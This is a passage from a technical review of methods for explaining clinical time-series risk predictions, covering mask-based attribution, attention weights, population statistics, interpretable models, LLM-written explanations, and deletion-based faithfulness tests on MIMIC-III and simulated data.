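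$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i},$$

where $\mu_{t,i}$ is the average of the same variable over nearby times. The other two rules use a bell-shaped weighting of nearby values or an average of current and past values.

Dynamask then adjusts the mask $M$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a\,\lVert \text{sort}(M) - r_a\rVert^2 + \lambda_c\sum_{t,i}|m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|.$$

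- The error term $\mathcal{L}_e$ measures how far the prediction moves when the model receives the blurred record.
- The area term sorts the mask values and compares them with $r_a$, a list in which a chosen fraction $a$ of the entries are 1 and the rest are 0. This limits how many readings the mask keeps and pushes each value towards 0 or 1.
- The smoothness term adds a cost whenever the mask value of a variable changes from one step to the next.

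All mask values start at 0.5, and the software typically takes 1,000 gradient steps while increasing $\lambda_a$. The early steps mostly identify which readings preserve the prediction, and the later steps move the mask values close to 0 or 1. To find the smallest adequate set of readings, the software repeats the search for several values of $a$ and keeps the smallest one whose error is acceptable. Each step needs the model's gradients, so Dynamask, unlike FIT and WinIT, doesn't work for tree ensembles or for a vendor's model that returns only predictions.

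Blurring can hide a value's importance. If a patient's heart rate has been 120 for two days, replacing each value with the average of nearby values still gives 120. The prediction doesn't change, so Dynamask can mark heart rate as unimportant even if heart rate accounts for most of the risk.

A deletion variant searches for the readings that change the prediction most when blurred. The two variants can disagree because a reading can be enough to produce a prediction without being necessary for it. The table compares the methods on two cases from the earlier sections, with absent readings set to their reference values and masks kept as small as possible.

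| Method | Interaction: the high risk needs both readings | Duplicates: either reading is enough |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.65 of 1.66 nats each | Full score for each |
| WinIT | 61 of 68 percentage points each | No credit for either |
| Mask that preserves the prediction | Keeps both | Keeps one, chosen arbitrarily |
| Deletion mask | Marks one, chosen arbitrarily | Marks both |

A mask that preserves the model's prediction may keep the diastolic blood pressure and drop the mean pressure, even though the model uses both. A clinician therefore cannot conclude that a dropped reading was irrelevant.

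Crabbé and van der Schaar reused FIT's state data but changed which readings counted as correct, arguing that one variable determines the outcome at every step, not only when the state changes. By this standard, Dynamask's precision averaged 0.88 across thresholds, compared with 0.44 for FIT. Both definitions are reasonable, but theirs covers the readings a prediction depends on rather than those that changed it. Dynamask also had an advantage, because its search considered only masks covering 15% to 35% of the readings, and the correct share was a third.

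Masks with values near 0 or 1 contain many ties, which makes the readings hard to rank. When Leung and colleagues ran the original state test, Dynamask scored 0.278 with one method of calculating the precision-recall score and 0.038 with another, while WinIT scored 0.26 with both. Ties would also be a problem in a display that lists the top three readings, because dozens of readings may share the top value.

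### What the smoothness term adds to the picture

The smoothness term contains only the mask, so it has the same effect whatever the model does. Suppose a model uses the lactates at 03:00 and 05:00 and ignores the one at 04:00. If the error term keeps the two useful readings at 1 and the area term allows for exactly two readings, then giving the 04:00 reading a mask value of $m$ costs

$$2\lambda_c(1-m) + \lambda_a m^2.$$

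The loss is lowest at $m = \lambda_c/\lambda_a$, or at 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. Any positive smoothness weight therefore gives the ignored reading some importance. If $\lambda_c$ is at least as large as $\lambda_a$, the picture shows one continuous three-hour episode.

The term also favours long episodes over single results. In the middle of a record, highlighting one reading adds a penalty of $2\lambda_c$, the same as highlighting a run of ten, because both involve one step up and one step down. Highlighting the last reading adds only $\lambda_c$, so the term also favours the latest measurements.

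Crabbé and van der Schaar describe smoothness as a prior belief or a user's preference, and include the smoothness term only where it seems relevant. In their state test, $\lambda_c$ was 1 and $\lambda_a$ ended at 10, so the ignored reading in the example would get only 0.1. On MIMIC-III they set $\lambda_c$ to zero. Yadav and Subbian recommended masks for critical care partly because the maps for two patients were smooth. However, where the smoothness term is active, a smooth map is weak evidence that the model itself responds to a sustained trend.

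### Learning the replacement as well

*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) illustrates another weakness of fixed blurring with a series of regular spikes. Blurring one spike breaks the pattern, which may change the prediction and make an unremarkable spike look important. Another ordinary spike would be a better replacement, but nearby values alone aren't enough to construct one.

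His method, ExtremalMask, trains a small network, $\text{NN}$, to produce replacements while it learns the mask:

$$\tilde{x} = m \times x + (1-m)\times \text{NN}(x).$$

It minimises

$$\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert \text{NN}(x)\rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $f$ is the risk model. The first term, the sum of the mask values, keeps few readings. The last keeps the prediction close to the original. Without the middle term, the network could simply copy the patient's record. The mask could then be zero everywhere with no change in the prediction, and the explanation would be empty. The middle term prevents this by pulling the replacements towards zero, which is each variable's average in rescaled data. ExtremalMask has no smoothness term and no area to choose in advance.

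The results still depend on the weights. On the hidden-state data, with both weights at 1, average precision was 0.89 and average recall, the share of important readings found, was 0.75. Lowering $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 reduced recall to 0.08. In real records nobody knows which readings are important, so a user could not check the weights this way.

Enguehard's clinical test used a network that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. He replaced the 20% of readings that each method ranked highest and measured how often the predicted outcome stayed the same, with lower figures being better.

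| Method | Replaced by the patient's average | Replaced by zero |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| ExtremalMask with replacements fixed at zero | 98.1% | 95.1% |
| ExtremalMask with learned replacements | 98.1% | 94.3% |

Most of the improvement over Dynamask did not depend on learned replacements. Enguehard suggests that many measurements vary little within a stay, so replacing a value with the patient's own average removes less information than replacing it with the population average. Learning the replacements helped slightly in one test and made no difference in the other. A version of the network that used only past values did at least as well as one that also used future values.

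Dynamask's result also differs from the one in its original paper, where it had the largest effect of all methods on MIMIC-III. Enguehard attributes some of the differences to faults in the original code. The original test also favoured Dynamask, because it replaced readings with their average over the stay. Dynamask had chosen those readings using almost the same replacement, the deletion variant with a 48-hour averaging window.

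ExtremalMask gave the most importance to the final hours. Enguehard checked this by masking parts of the record directly. Masking early hours had little effect, but masking the last 12 hours turned every prediction of death into one of survival. He notes that the method cannot show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk, which he calls an inherent limitation of such methods.

Later work focused on more realistic replacements. In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues argued that zeros and averages can produce unrealistic inputs, while blurred or learned values can stay so close to the original that they still reveal the outcome. Their method, ContraLSP, trains its replacements to resemble those for dissimilar patients. It adds random noise to the mask values and cuts them off at 0 and 1, and it replaces the penalty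 on jumps with a trend learned from the data. *TimeX++* (2024) trains a network to produce altered records that look like the training data and keep the original prediction. However, Jang and colleagues found that ExtremalMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ all did worse than integrated gradients in a test on MIMIC-III.

*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) trains masks to find readings that are both sufficient and necessary for a prediction, which addresses the disagreement between the preserving and deletion variants. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) masks slow and fast oscillations at each moment instead of single readings. It still includes a smoothness term, now along both time and frequency, so its maps can also show connected regions that the model doesn't use as a whole.

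## Attention weights, simple statistics and interpretable models as alternatives

Attention weights, simple statistics and interpretable models can also indicate which measurements matter. Some need less computation than attribution methods or are easier to read, but each measures importance in a different sense.

| Approach | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attribution | How much did each reading contribute to this patient's prediction? |
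| Attention weights | How heavily did the network weight each time step when it combined them? |
| Odds ratio | How much more common are such values among patients who died? |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does the model lose, over all patients, if this variable is scrambled? |
| Readable model | By what rule does the model turn measurements into a risk? |
| Language-model explanation | What is a plausible clinical account of these values and this risk? |

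### What an attention weight measures

A network with attention computes a positive weight for each time step. The weights add up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the steps' hidden states. The weights are available for every prediction without extra computation, which makes them a convenient, though not necessarily accurate, measure of each step's importance.

Suppose the last layer gives each hidden state a score, and the log-odds are the weighted sum of the scores.

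| Time | Attention weight | Score | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:00 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 12:00 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The 08:00 step has the largest weight but contributes nothing, and the 12:00 step lowers the risk, which its weight can't show. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at 10:00 summarises everything since admission, so a large weight on it may have little to do with the readings taken at 10:00.

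Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a network that avoids both problems. It predicts from a patient's past visits, each recorded as a list of diagnosis, drug and procedure codes:

1. A matrix $E$ turns the codes $x_j$ of visit $j$ into a list of numbers $v_j = Ex_j$. No information from other visits enters $v_j$.
2. A recurrent network runs through the visits from newest to oldest and produces one weight $\alpha_j$ per visit.
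3. A second recurrent network produces a list $\beta_j$, with a value between −1 and 1 for each entry of $v_j$.
4. The model adds up $\alpha_j\beta_j \odot v_j$ over all visits, multiplies the sum by a final set of weights $w$, and adds a constant to get the log-odds.

Once the weights are known, the rest is plain addition, so the contribution of variable $k$ at visit $j$ is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot E_k)\, x_{j,k},$$

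where $E_k$ is the column of $E$ for that variable. The contributions have signs and add up to the log-odds minus the constant.

Choi and colleagues trained RETAIN to predict heart failure, using 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. Its ranking score was 0.871, the same as that of an ordinary recurrent network. For one patient with a predicted risk of 24.7%, recent heart rhythm and valve disease contributed most, and old skin conditions contributed almost nothing. The predicted risk fell to 9.0% when the researchers reversed the order of the visits, and to 21.7% when they instead added two heart drugs to the record. The drop after adding the drugs shows only how the model responds to the drug codes, although the researchers took it to suggest that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk.

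The formula treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed, although both depend on the patient's data. In the worked example, the log-odds can be written with an input-dependent weight on lactate or on heart rate:

$$-3 + (0.5 + 0.5H)L + 0.5H \quad\text{or}\quad -3 + 0.5L + (0.5 + 0.5L)H.$$

Both versions compute the same function, but with $L = H = 2$, the first gives lactate a contribution of 3 and heart rate 1, while the second gives lactate 1 and heart rate 3. RETAIN's contributions can therefore depend on where the network stores an interaction. They also don't predict the effect of changing a measurement. In the first version, returning the heart rate to 80 lowers the log-odds by 3, three times its contribution, because lactate's weight drops too.

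### The dispute over attention

Most networks with attention lack RETAIN's simple structure. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights still explain the predictions of such networks. They used a recurrent network that read each text in both directions, and their texts included discharge summaries from MIMIC-III.

Their first test compared attention with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For recognising diabetes and the type of anaemia from discharge summaries, the average correlation was between 0.38 and 0.47. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was between 0.68 and 0.81. This fits the explanation that recurrent hidden states mix information from the whole document.

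In their second test, Jain and Wallace searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and usually found some. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was the same. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for it. Patients recorded as diabetic were an exception. Changing the weights changed their predictions considerably, probably because a few words are almost enough to identify diabetes.

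Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but rejected the conclusion drawn from the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them. A yes-or-no prediction is a single number computed from perhaps hundreds of weights, so we should expect other weights to give the same number. Attention might still provide one of several possible explanations.

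"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes first checking whether a model needs attention at all, by training it with all weights equal. If the model performs just as well, its learned weights explain nothing. Equal weights lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for classifying news articles.

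Another test used the learned weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. For diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights and 0.404 with equal ones, so the weights carried information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a second full network to make similar predictions with different attention weights. In the simpler network, these weights were much less useful for diabetes, scoring 0.503, but for anaemia they scored 0.932, against 0.931 for the original weights. A different set of weights therefore worked just as well on one of the two clinical tasks, which supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper suggests.

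A hospital can run the equal-weights check on its own model, but passing it doesn't make the attention weights shares of the predicted risk. Some clinical papers still present them that way. *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, 2026), for example, describes attention over visits and diseases as a decomposition of mortality risk in intensive care.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

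Raw attention is even harder to interpret in transformers, because they stack many layers, each with several sets of attention weights called heads. Information also bypasses attention through skip connections, which copy a layer's input to its output. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out that simply multiplying the attention maps of successive layers ignores the nonlinear steps between them.

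Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf first tackled this in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) by adapting relevance propagation to attention and skip connections. A simpler version followed from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads. With $\bar{A}$ as the result, the relevance map $R$ is updated from layer to layer by

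$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

At the start, each time step is relevant only to itself. The added $R$ on the right accounts for the skip connection.

In the three-step example, the gradient for each weight is that step's score, so the method gives 0 to 08:00, 1.2 to 10:00 and 0 to 12:00. A step with a large weight but no effect no longer gets a large attribution. But because the method drops negative products, it can't show that the noon readings lowered the risk. It also gives attributions only to the units the transformer attends to. If one unit is an hour with all its measurements, the method can't separate lactate from heart rate. The method takes little compute, and in the benchmark by Fan and colleagues it usually beat integrated gradients on faithfulness.

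### Odds ratios and the Rothman index

Some explanations do not use the model. For example, one can divide a variable's values into ranges and count how often each range occurs among patients who died and among those who survived. Hardt and colleagues compared their gradient methods with two statistics of this kind.

Take 1,000 invented lactate values:

| Lactate | From patients who died | From patients who survived |
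|---|---|---|
| Above 2 mmol/L | 60 | 180 |
| 2 mmol/L or below | 40 | 720 |

The odds of death are 60/180 in the upper range and 40/720 in the lower, so the odds ratio for a high lactate is 6. The Rothman index, as Hardt and colleagues define it, divides the risk in a range by the risk at the variable's average value. The risk in the upper range is 60/240, or 25%. If it is 10% at the average lactate, the index is 2.5. (The name comes from a 2013 measure of patient condition by Michael Rothman and colleagues.)

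Neither statistic refers to a patient's earlier values. To explain a rise in risk, Hardt and colleagues therefore subtract the highest weight that the same test had up to the clinician's last look at time $t_0$:

$$a_t^{\text{change}} = a_t - \max_{t' \le t_0} a_{t'}.$$

An unchanged lactate of 3 now gets zero. So does a lactate that was 3 two days ago, returned to normal and has just risen to 3 again, although the relapse is new information. Subtracting the most recent earlier weight, a variant they mention, would detect the relapse. Both versions miss changes that stay within the same range.

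These numbers describe the patient population, so they don't depend on which model the hospital uses. In the earlier example, lactate and heart rate always rise together, and the model's log-odds are $-3 + L$. If patients die at the rates it predicts, the odds of death are $e^{-1}$ when both values are high and $e^{-3}$ when both are normal. The odds ratio is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, for both lactate and heart rate, even though the model doesn't use heart rate.

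The statistics also reflect how staff treat and monitor patients. One patient's ventilator delivered 500 ml per breath, a normal volume that was nevertheless associated with high risk. Staff record this volume only for patients on ventilators. Even among those patients, doctors more often fix it at 500 ml in serious cases and may switch to another setting as the patient improves. A clinician would learn nothing from this association about what had gone wrong. Still, the clinicians who rated explanations in the study by Hardt and colleagues preferred both statistics to attention.

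### Importance over a whole population

Permutation importance does involve the model, but not any particular patient. Shuffling one hour of a series at a time works badly, because the neighbouring hours contain nearly the same information. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, introduced a method called TIME that exchanges whole stretches of a variable's history between patients. The importance of a stretch is the average increase in the model's prediction error. For each variable, TIME asks three questions in turn:

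1. Does exchanging the entire series increase the error?
2. If so, what is the shortest window that accounts for nearly all of the effect? A binary search moves the two ends inwards for as long as the parts left outside have little importance.
3. Does the order of values matter? TIME shuffles each patient's own values within the window and checks whether the error rises.

Statistical tests at each stage limit the proportion of false findings.

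Sood and Craven applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III. Of its 76 inputs, which included missingness indicators, 31 were important. The important time windows for these inputs almost always covered the more recent hours. For some inputs the order of the values within the window also mattered, so the network may have been responding to trends. A new LSTM trained on only these inputs and windows had a ranking score of 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for random selections of the same size. The selected data evidently contained almost all the information needed for the task, though the retrained network could have used it differently from the original.

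TIME requires regular series of equal length and assumes a single important window per variable. Like marginal Shapley values, it also creates unrealistic records.

Because the score measures error, it can differ from attribution even on average. Suppose a model has learned a chance pattern and responds strongly to a measurement unrelated to death. Shuffling that measurement doesn't make the predictions worse on average, so its importance is about zero. An attribution would still show that the measurement changes individual patients' predicted risks, which an auditor looking for spurious inputs needs to see.

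### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can understand without a separate explanation. An explanation added afterwards can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. Users also get no warning of where the explanation is wrong. Rudin also disputed that simple models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables.

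Choi and colleagues started from the usual objection to interpretable models, which is that they lose accuracy because they discard the order of events. In their heart failure test, logistic regression scored 0.790 and RETAIN scored 0.871. But the regression received only a count of each code, so some of the gap may come from this crude summary of the record rather than from the simplicity of the model.

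Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet (2026), in *Temporal Sepsis Modeling*, improved the summary instead. Their software builds features such as the lowest blood pH at times when lactate was above 2.5, and keeps the informative ones. A weighted naive Bayes classifier then adds up the evidence:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{P(\text{sepsis})}{P(\text{no sepsis})} + \sum_j W_j \ln\frac{P(V_j \mid \text{sepsis})}{P(V_j \mid \text{no sepsis})},$$

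where $V_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $W_j$ its weight. With 98 features, the model had a ranking score of 0.983, compared with 0.985 for two tree ensembles and 0.945 for an LSTM. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.971 for what appears to be the same model.) The tree ensembles used the same constructed features, so these results support the feature building more than the classifier. The 3,940 patients were also unusually easy to work with, since about half had sepsis and all had complete hourly records.

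Lemaire and colleagues explain individual predictions with Shapley values. This is unproblematic here because each feature's Shapley value in log-odds is its term in the model's sum minus that term's average. But these values are assigned to features rather than individual readings, and one temperature reading can enter several features.

A readable model may still not make medical sense. For three of five high-risk patients in the paper, the largest contribution came from a minimum exhaled carbon dioxide between 30.95 and 31.15, measured while calcium was above a threshold. Such a narrow band has no obvious clinical meaning and may result from filled-in values. An auditor can at least see the band and question it, which supports Rudin's position.

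Only the last step of the odds-structured survival model of Versnjak and colleagues is easy to interpret. A simple formula combines the model's two outputs into log-odds, but an ordinary neural network computes those outputs, so relevance propagation is needed to trace them back to the patient's data. The structure did not reduce accuracy. Among 9,105 seriously ill patients, the model ranked 83% of comparable pairs correctly by survival, compared with 82% for the best competing model. In a much smaller group with a narrowed aorta, a conventional Cox regression did slightly better, though the uncertainty was large. The model takes one set of measurements per patient, not repeated measurements over time.

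Even a fully readable formula leaves open how to divide an interaction, such as $0.5LH$ in the worked example, between two variables.

### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn a patient's values into a paragraph that sounds like a colleague's assessment. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, using a tree ensemble that predicts death from data collected in the first 24 hours of intensive care. They gave a small language model the patient's data and the predicted risk, but no access to the ensemble. One version used a single prompt, and the other worked in four steps: interpreting the data, applying guidelines, considering possible causes and writing the explanation.

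For 14 patients, the team compared the factors in each explanation with the three variables that had the largest SHAP values. Overlap is the number of shared variables divided by the number of distinct variables in the two lists, so two lists of three variables with one in common have an overlap of 0.2.

| Average score | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with top SHAP variables | 0.171 | 0.077 |
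| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |

Half of the explanations from the single prompt shared no variable with the SHAP list. The four-step version cited far more guidelines and was slightly more plausible, but it overlapped with the SHAP list less than half as much as the single prompt did. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few patients and the scoring was automated, and SHAP values are only one kind of attribution.

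However, the reason for the low overlap doesn't depend on the sample. Suppose a second risk model uses lactate alone, with log-odds of $-3 + 2L$. For the patient with a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 120, it also predicts 73%. A correct attribution gives heart rate 2 units for the original model and none for the second. The language model receives the same values and the same 73% for both models, so it can't distinguish them. A larger language model would probably write a better paragraph, but it would have the same limit unless someone also gave it an attribution.

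## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the model

Two models can arrive at the same risk for a patient in different ways, so a test of faithfulness has to involve the model itself. The two-variable model is small enough to check by hand. For a neural network with thousands of inputs, researchers have to choose a few informative changes to the inputs and measure their effect on the prediction.

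The simplest check is to add up the attributions and compare the total with the prediction. This catches programming errors, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods with completeness pass it trivially. An explanation that gave every reading in the record an equal share of the risk would also pass.

### Simulated records with known answers

A good first test uses simulated records in which researchers have planted the important readings. They train a model on these records and check whether an attribution method ranks the planted readings highest. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) includes such a test because the test doesn't alter any readings, so no one has to decide what should replace a removed value.

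*ShapeX* (2025) compared attribution methods on two simulated datasets, using a precision-recall measure. Integrated gradients scored 0.475 and 0.514, higher than Dynamask, WinIT and TimeX++ on both datasets. The paper's own method scored 0.742 and 0.817.

However, the known answer describes the data, and the model may have learned something else. In an example from *CENDRe* (2026), some series contain a square shape and others don't. A model can learn to recognise the absence of the square as easily as its presence. A faithful attribution would then highlight empty stretches, and it would be scored as wrong if only the square counted as correct. *CENDRe* therefore counts the empty stretches as correct too.

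Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In the forecasting benchmark of *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, TIMING scored close to chance with its default settings, under which the segments it holds at their real values fill the benchmark's 96-step window. This suggests that the defaults were wrong for these data. Dynamask and ExtremalMask had an advantage in the same benchmark because they were given the number of readings to select, which nobody knows for a real patient.

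The same method can also score very differently in different papers. On the simulated data with hidden states, Crabbé and van der Schaar reported an average precision of 0.88 for Dynamask. On their version of the data, Jang and colleagues measured 0.34 for Dynamask and 0.93 for DeepLIFT. If a third of the readings are important, as in the original test, random guessing would score about 0.34.

### Comparing with a random ranking

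A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how a random ranking of the readings would score on the same test. This comparison is easy to run, and it matters most for deletion tests, which remove readings in order of importance and measure how much the prediction changes.

Two common deletion scores are comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability after removing the top-ranked readings, and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those readings. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The table shows results from *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* for one model on MIMIC-III.

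| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, top 20% | Sufficiency, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| Attention | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| Dynamask | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.008 |

All three methods beat the random ranking on comprehensiveness, but none did on sufficiency. Without the random ranking in the last row for comparison, a drop of 0.01 after discarding 80% of the record would look excellent.

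An attribution method can beat random rankings on average without every explanation being faithful. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested a method on 30 sales series and found that its rankings clearly beat random ones overall. But in the deletion test, the advantage varied between series by about as much as the average advantage, so it may have been small or absent for some series. A hospital that tests a method on many patients should expect similar variation.

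### Deletion tests and effects that cancel

Some deletion tests measure how much the model's accuracy falls. Jang and colleagues object that accuracy depends on the patients' actual outcomes as well as on the model. Such a test can miss a chance pattern that the model relies on, as permutation importance can, so the change in the prediction is a better measure of faithfulness.

Even then, a deletion test checks only the order of the readings, not their shares. In the worked example, replacing either the lactate or the heart rate with its reference value lowers the risk from 73% to 12%, and then replacing the other lowers it to 5%, so the test can't show whether lactate should get 1, 2 or 3 of the 4 units of log-odds.

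Removing many readings at once is also a problem because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 50%. One reading raises it by 30 percentage points, another lowers it by 30, and two minor readings raise it by 5 each. A correct ranking puts the two strong readings first, but removing both leaves the risk at 50%, so the ranking scores zero if the score is the change in risk. A poor ranking that starts with the two minor readings scores 10 points.

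Jang and colleagues' solution is to remove the readings one at a time and add up the sizes of the changes. Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

$$\text{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\rVert_1,$$

where $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the record without the $k$ readings that have the largest attributions, ignoring signs. The double bars add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all outcomes, so a yes-or-no outcome counts each change in risk twice. In the example, the correct ranking scores 2 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.2 and the poor one 0.2.

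The counterpart, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), starts from the other end of the ranking:

$$\text{CPP}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow})\big\rVert_1,$$

where $x_k^{\downarrow}$ lacks the $k$ readings with the smallest attributions. A good method has a high CPD and a low CPP.

When Jang and colleagues explained predictions of death in MIMIC-III, the ranking of the attribution methods depended on the measure used. The accuracy column shows how many predicted outcomes stayed the same after the test removed 10% of the readings at once, so lower accuracy is better.

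| Method | Accuracy after removing 10% | CPD, 50 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed value | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Both rows for integrated gradients use the same attributions. Ranking them by signed value removes readings that all push the prediction the same way, and this alone produces the best accuracy score in the table. Ranking them by size does better on CPD. The difference in how many readings the two tests remove doesn't explain the reversal. When the CPD test also removed 10%, TIMING scored 0.597, integrated gradients 0.549, ExtremalMask 0.305 and ContraLSP 0.051.

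CPD counts every change as positive, so even a random ranking scores above zero. Jang and colleagues' main comparison covers 14 methods but has no random ranking, so a reader can't tell whether FIT's 0.015 or ContraLSP's 0.013 is better than chance. With 50 readings, TIMING's lead over integrated gradients is only about as large as the standard error of either score.

The order of removal can also inflate the score. Suppose the log-odds are 0, two readings each add 2 units and two others each subtract 2. If the test removes the two positive readings first, the risk goes from 50% to 12%, 2%, 12% and back to 50%, a total change of 96 percentage points. If it alternates between positive and negative readings, the risk moves between 50% and 12% four times, a total change of 152 points. Jang and colleagues warn against using the signs to order the readings this way.

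Kim and colleagues add that CPD largely ignores the order within the top $K$ readings and doesn't use the sizes of the attributions. They propose several additional measures. One averages the CPD over shorter lists, which rewards a method for putting the strongest readings first. Another is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in the prediction when the test removes each reading. This correlation was 0.40 for SWING on MIMIC-III, 0.17 for integrated gradients and 0.04 for Dynamask, so even the best method's attributions were only a rough guide to the size of each change.

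### What replaces a removed reading

A model needs a value in every cell, so a deletion test replaces readings rather than removing them. Kim and colleagues compared three replacements using SWING's attributions for an LSTM on MIMIC-III. They also used a generative model's error to measure how unrealistic the altered records were. CPD values are in thousandths.

| Replacement | CPD | Unrealistic-input score |
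|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Forward filling | 12.98 | 0.093 |

The attributions were the same in all three rows, but the score more than doubled when zeros replaced forward-filled values. Kim and colleagues conclude that zeros exaggerate the effect by creating unrealistic inputs, and they use forward filling in their other tests. (Their main comparison gives SWING a CPD of 23.87 with forward filling, so some other setting must have differed.)

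Forward filling probably also lowers the score because it removes less information. It leaves a steady heart rate unchanged, as Dynamask's blurring does. This favours methods such as SWING, which give no credit to values that haven't changed. It suits an explanation of the latest change in risk, but not of why the risk is high.

The value that replaces removed readings can also affect which method scores best. In the MIMIC-III test by Jang and colleagues, TIMING scored 0.597 and integrated gradients 0.549 when the replacement was zero. With averages, the scores were 0.250 and 0.243, and a gradient-based version of SHAP tied with TIMING. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods also varied with the replacement. A result that holds for only one replacement is weak evidence about the attribution, so it makes sense to test at least two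 replacements.

### Patients whose prediction hardly moves

Some predictions barely change whichever readings are replaced. Suppose a test of the two-variable model replaces a patient's readings with the reference patient's values. A predicted risk of 73% can fall a long way, but a patient whose lactate and heart rate are almost normal already has a predicted risk close to the reference patient's 4.7%. Replacing her readings barely changes the prediction, even if her attribution is perfect.

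Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found this kind of asymmetry in real but non-medical data. They tested five attribution methods on four datasets with a degradation score, which compares two orders of removal:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{least}} - q_i^{\text{most}}\big).$$

Here $q_i^{\text{least}}$ is the probability of the predicted class after replacing the $i$ least important values, and $q_i^{\text{most}}$ is that probability after replacing the $i$ most important ones. A score near 1 is good, and a score of 0 means the order of replacement made no difference.

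In FordB, one of the datasets, a network sorted series into class 0 or class 1. With one attribution method, the scores for class 1 varied widely and were often high, while those for class 0 stayed close to zero for every type of replacement. Baer and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate the replacement values with class 0, so inserting them into a class 0 series would support the prediction instead of weakening it.

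An average over both classes hides the difference between them. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average of 0.5 looks moderately good. Baer and colleagues suggest subtracting half the difference between the class averages from this score, which gives 0 in this case. They also recommend reporting each class separately, which seems more useful for a hospital because the adjusted score doesn't show which patients the test failed to cover. In the HiRID data that Yadav and Subbian used, fewer than 5% of the time steps precede circulatory failure, so an average over all time steps would show very little about how well a method explains the alerts.

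In a second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared deletion tests directly with known answers. They planted a pattern in each simulated series. The pattern had one of four shapes, such as a pulse or a sine wave, and was either taller or longer in class 1 than in class 0, which gave eight datasets. They scored the same attributions from three methods both by deletion and against the planted pattern.

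Attributions for class 1 matched the known answers better than those for class 0 in seven of the eight datasets, but did worse in the deletion test in six. Across individual series, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. An attribution that located the planted pattern well was therefore not much more likely to do well in the deletion test.

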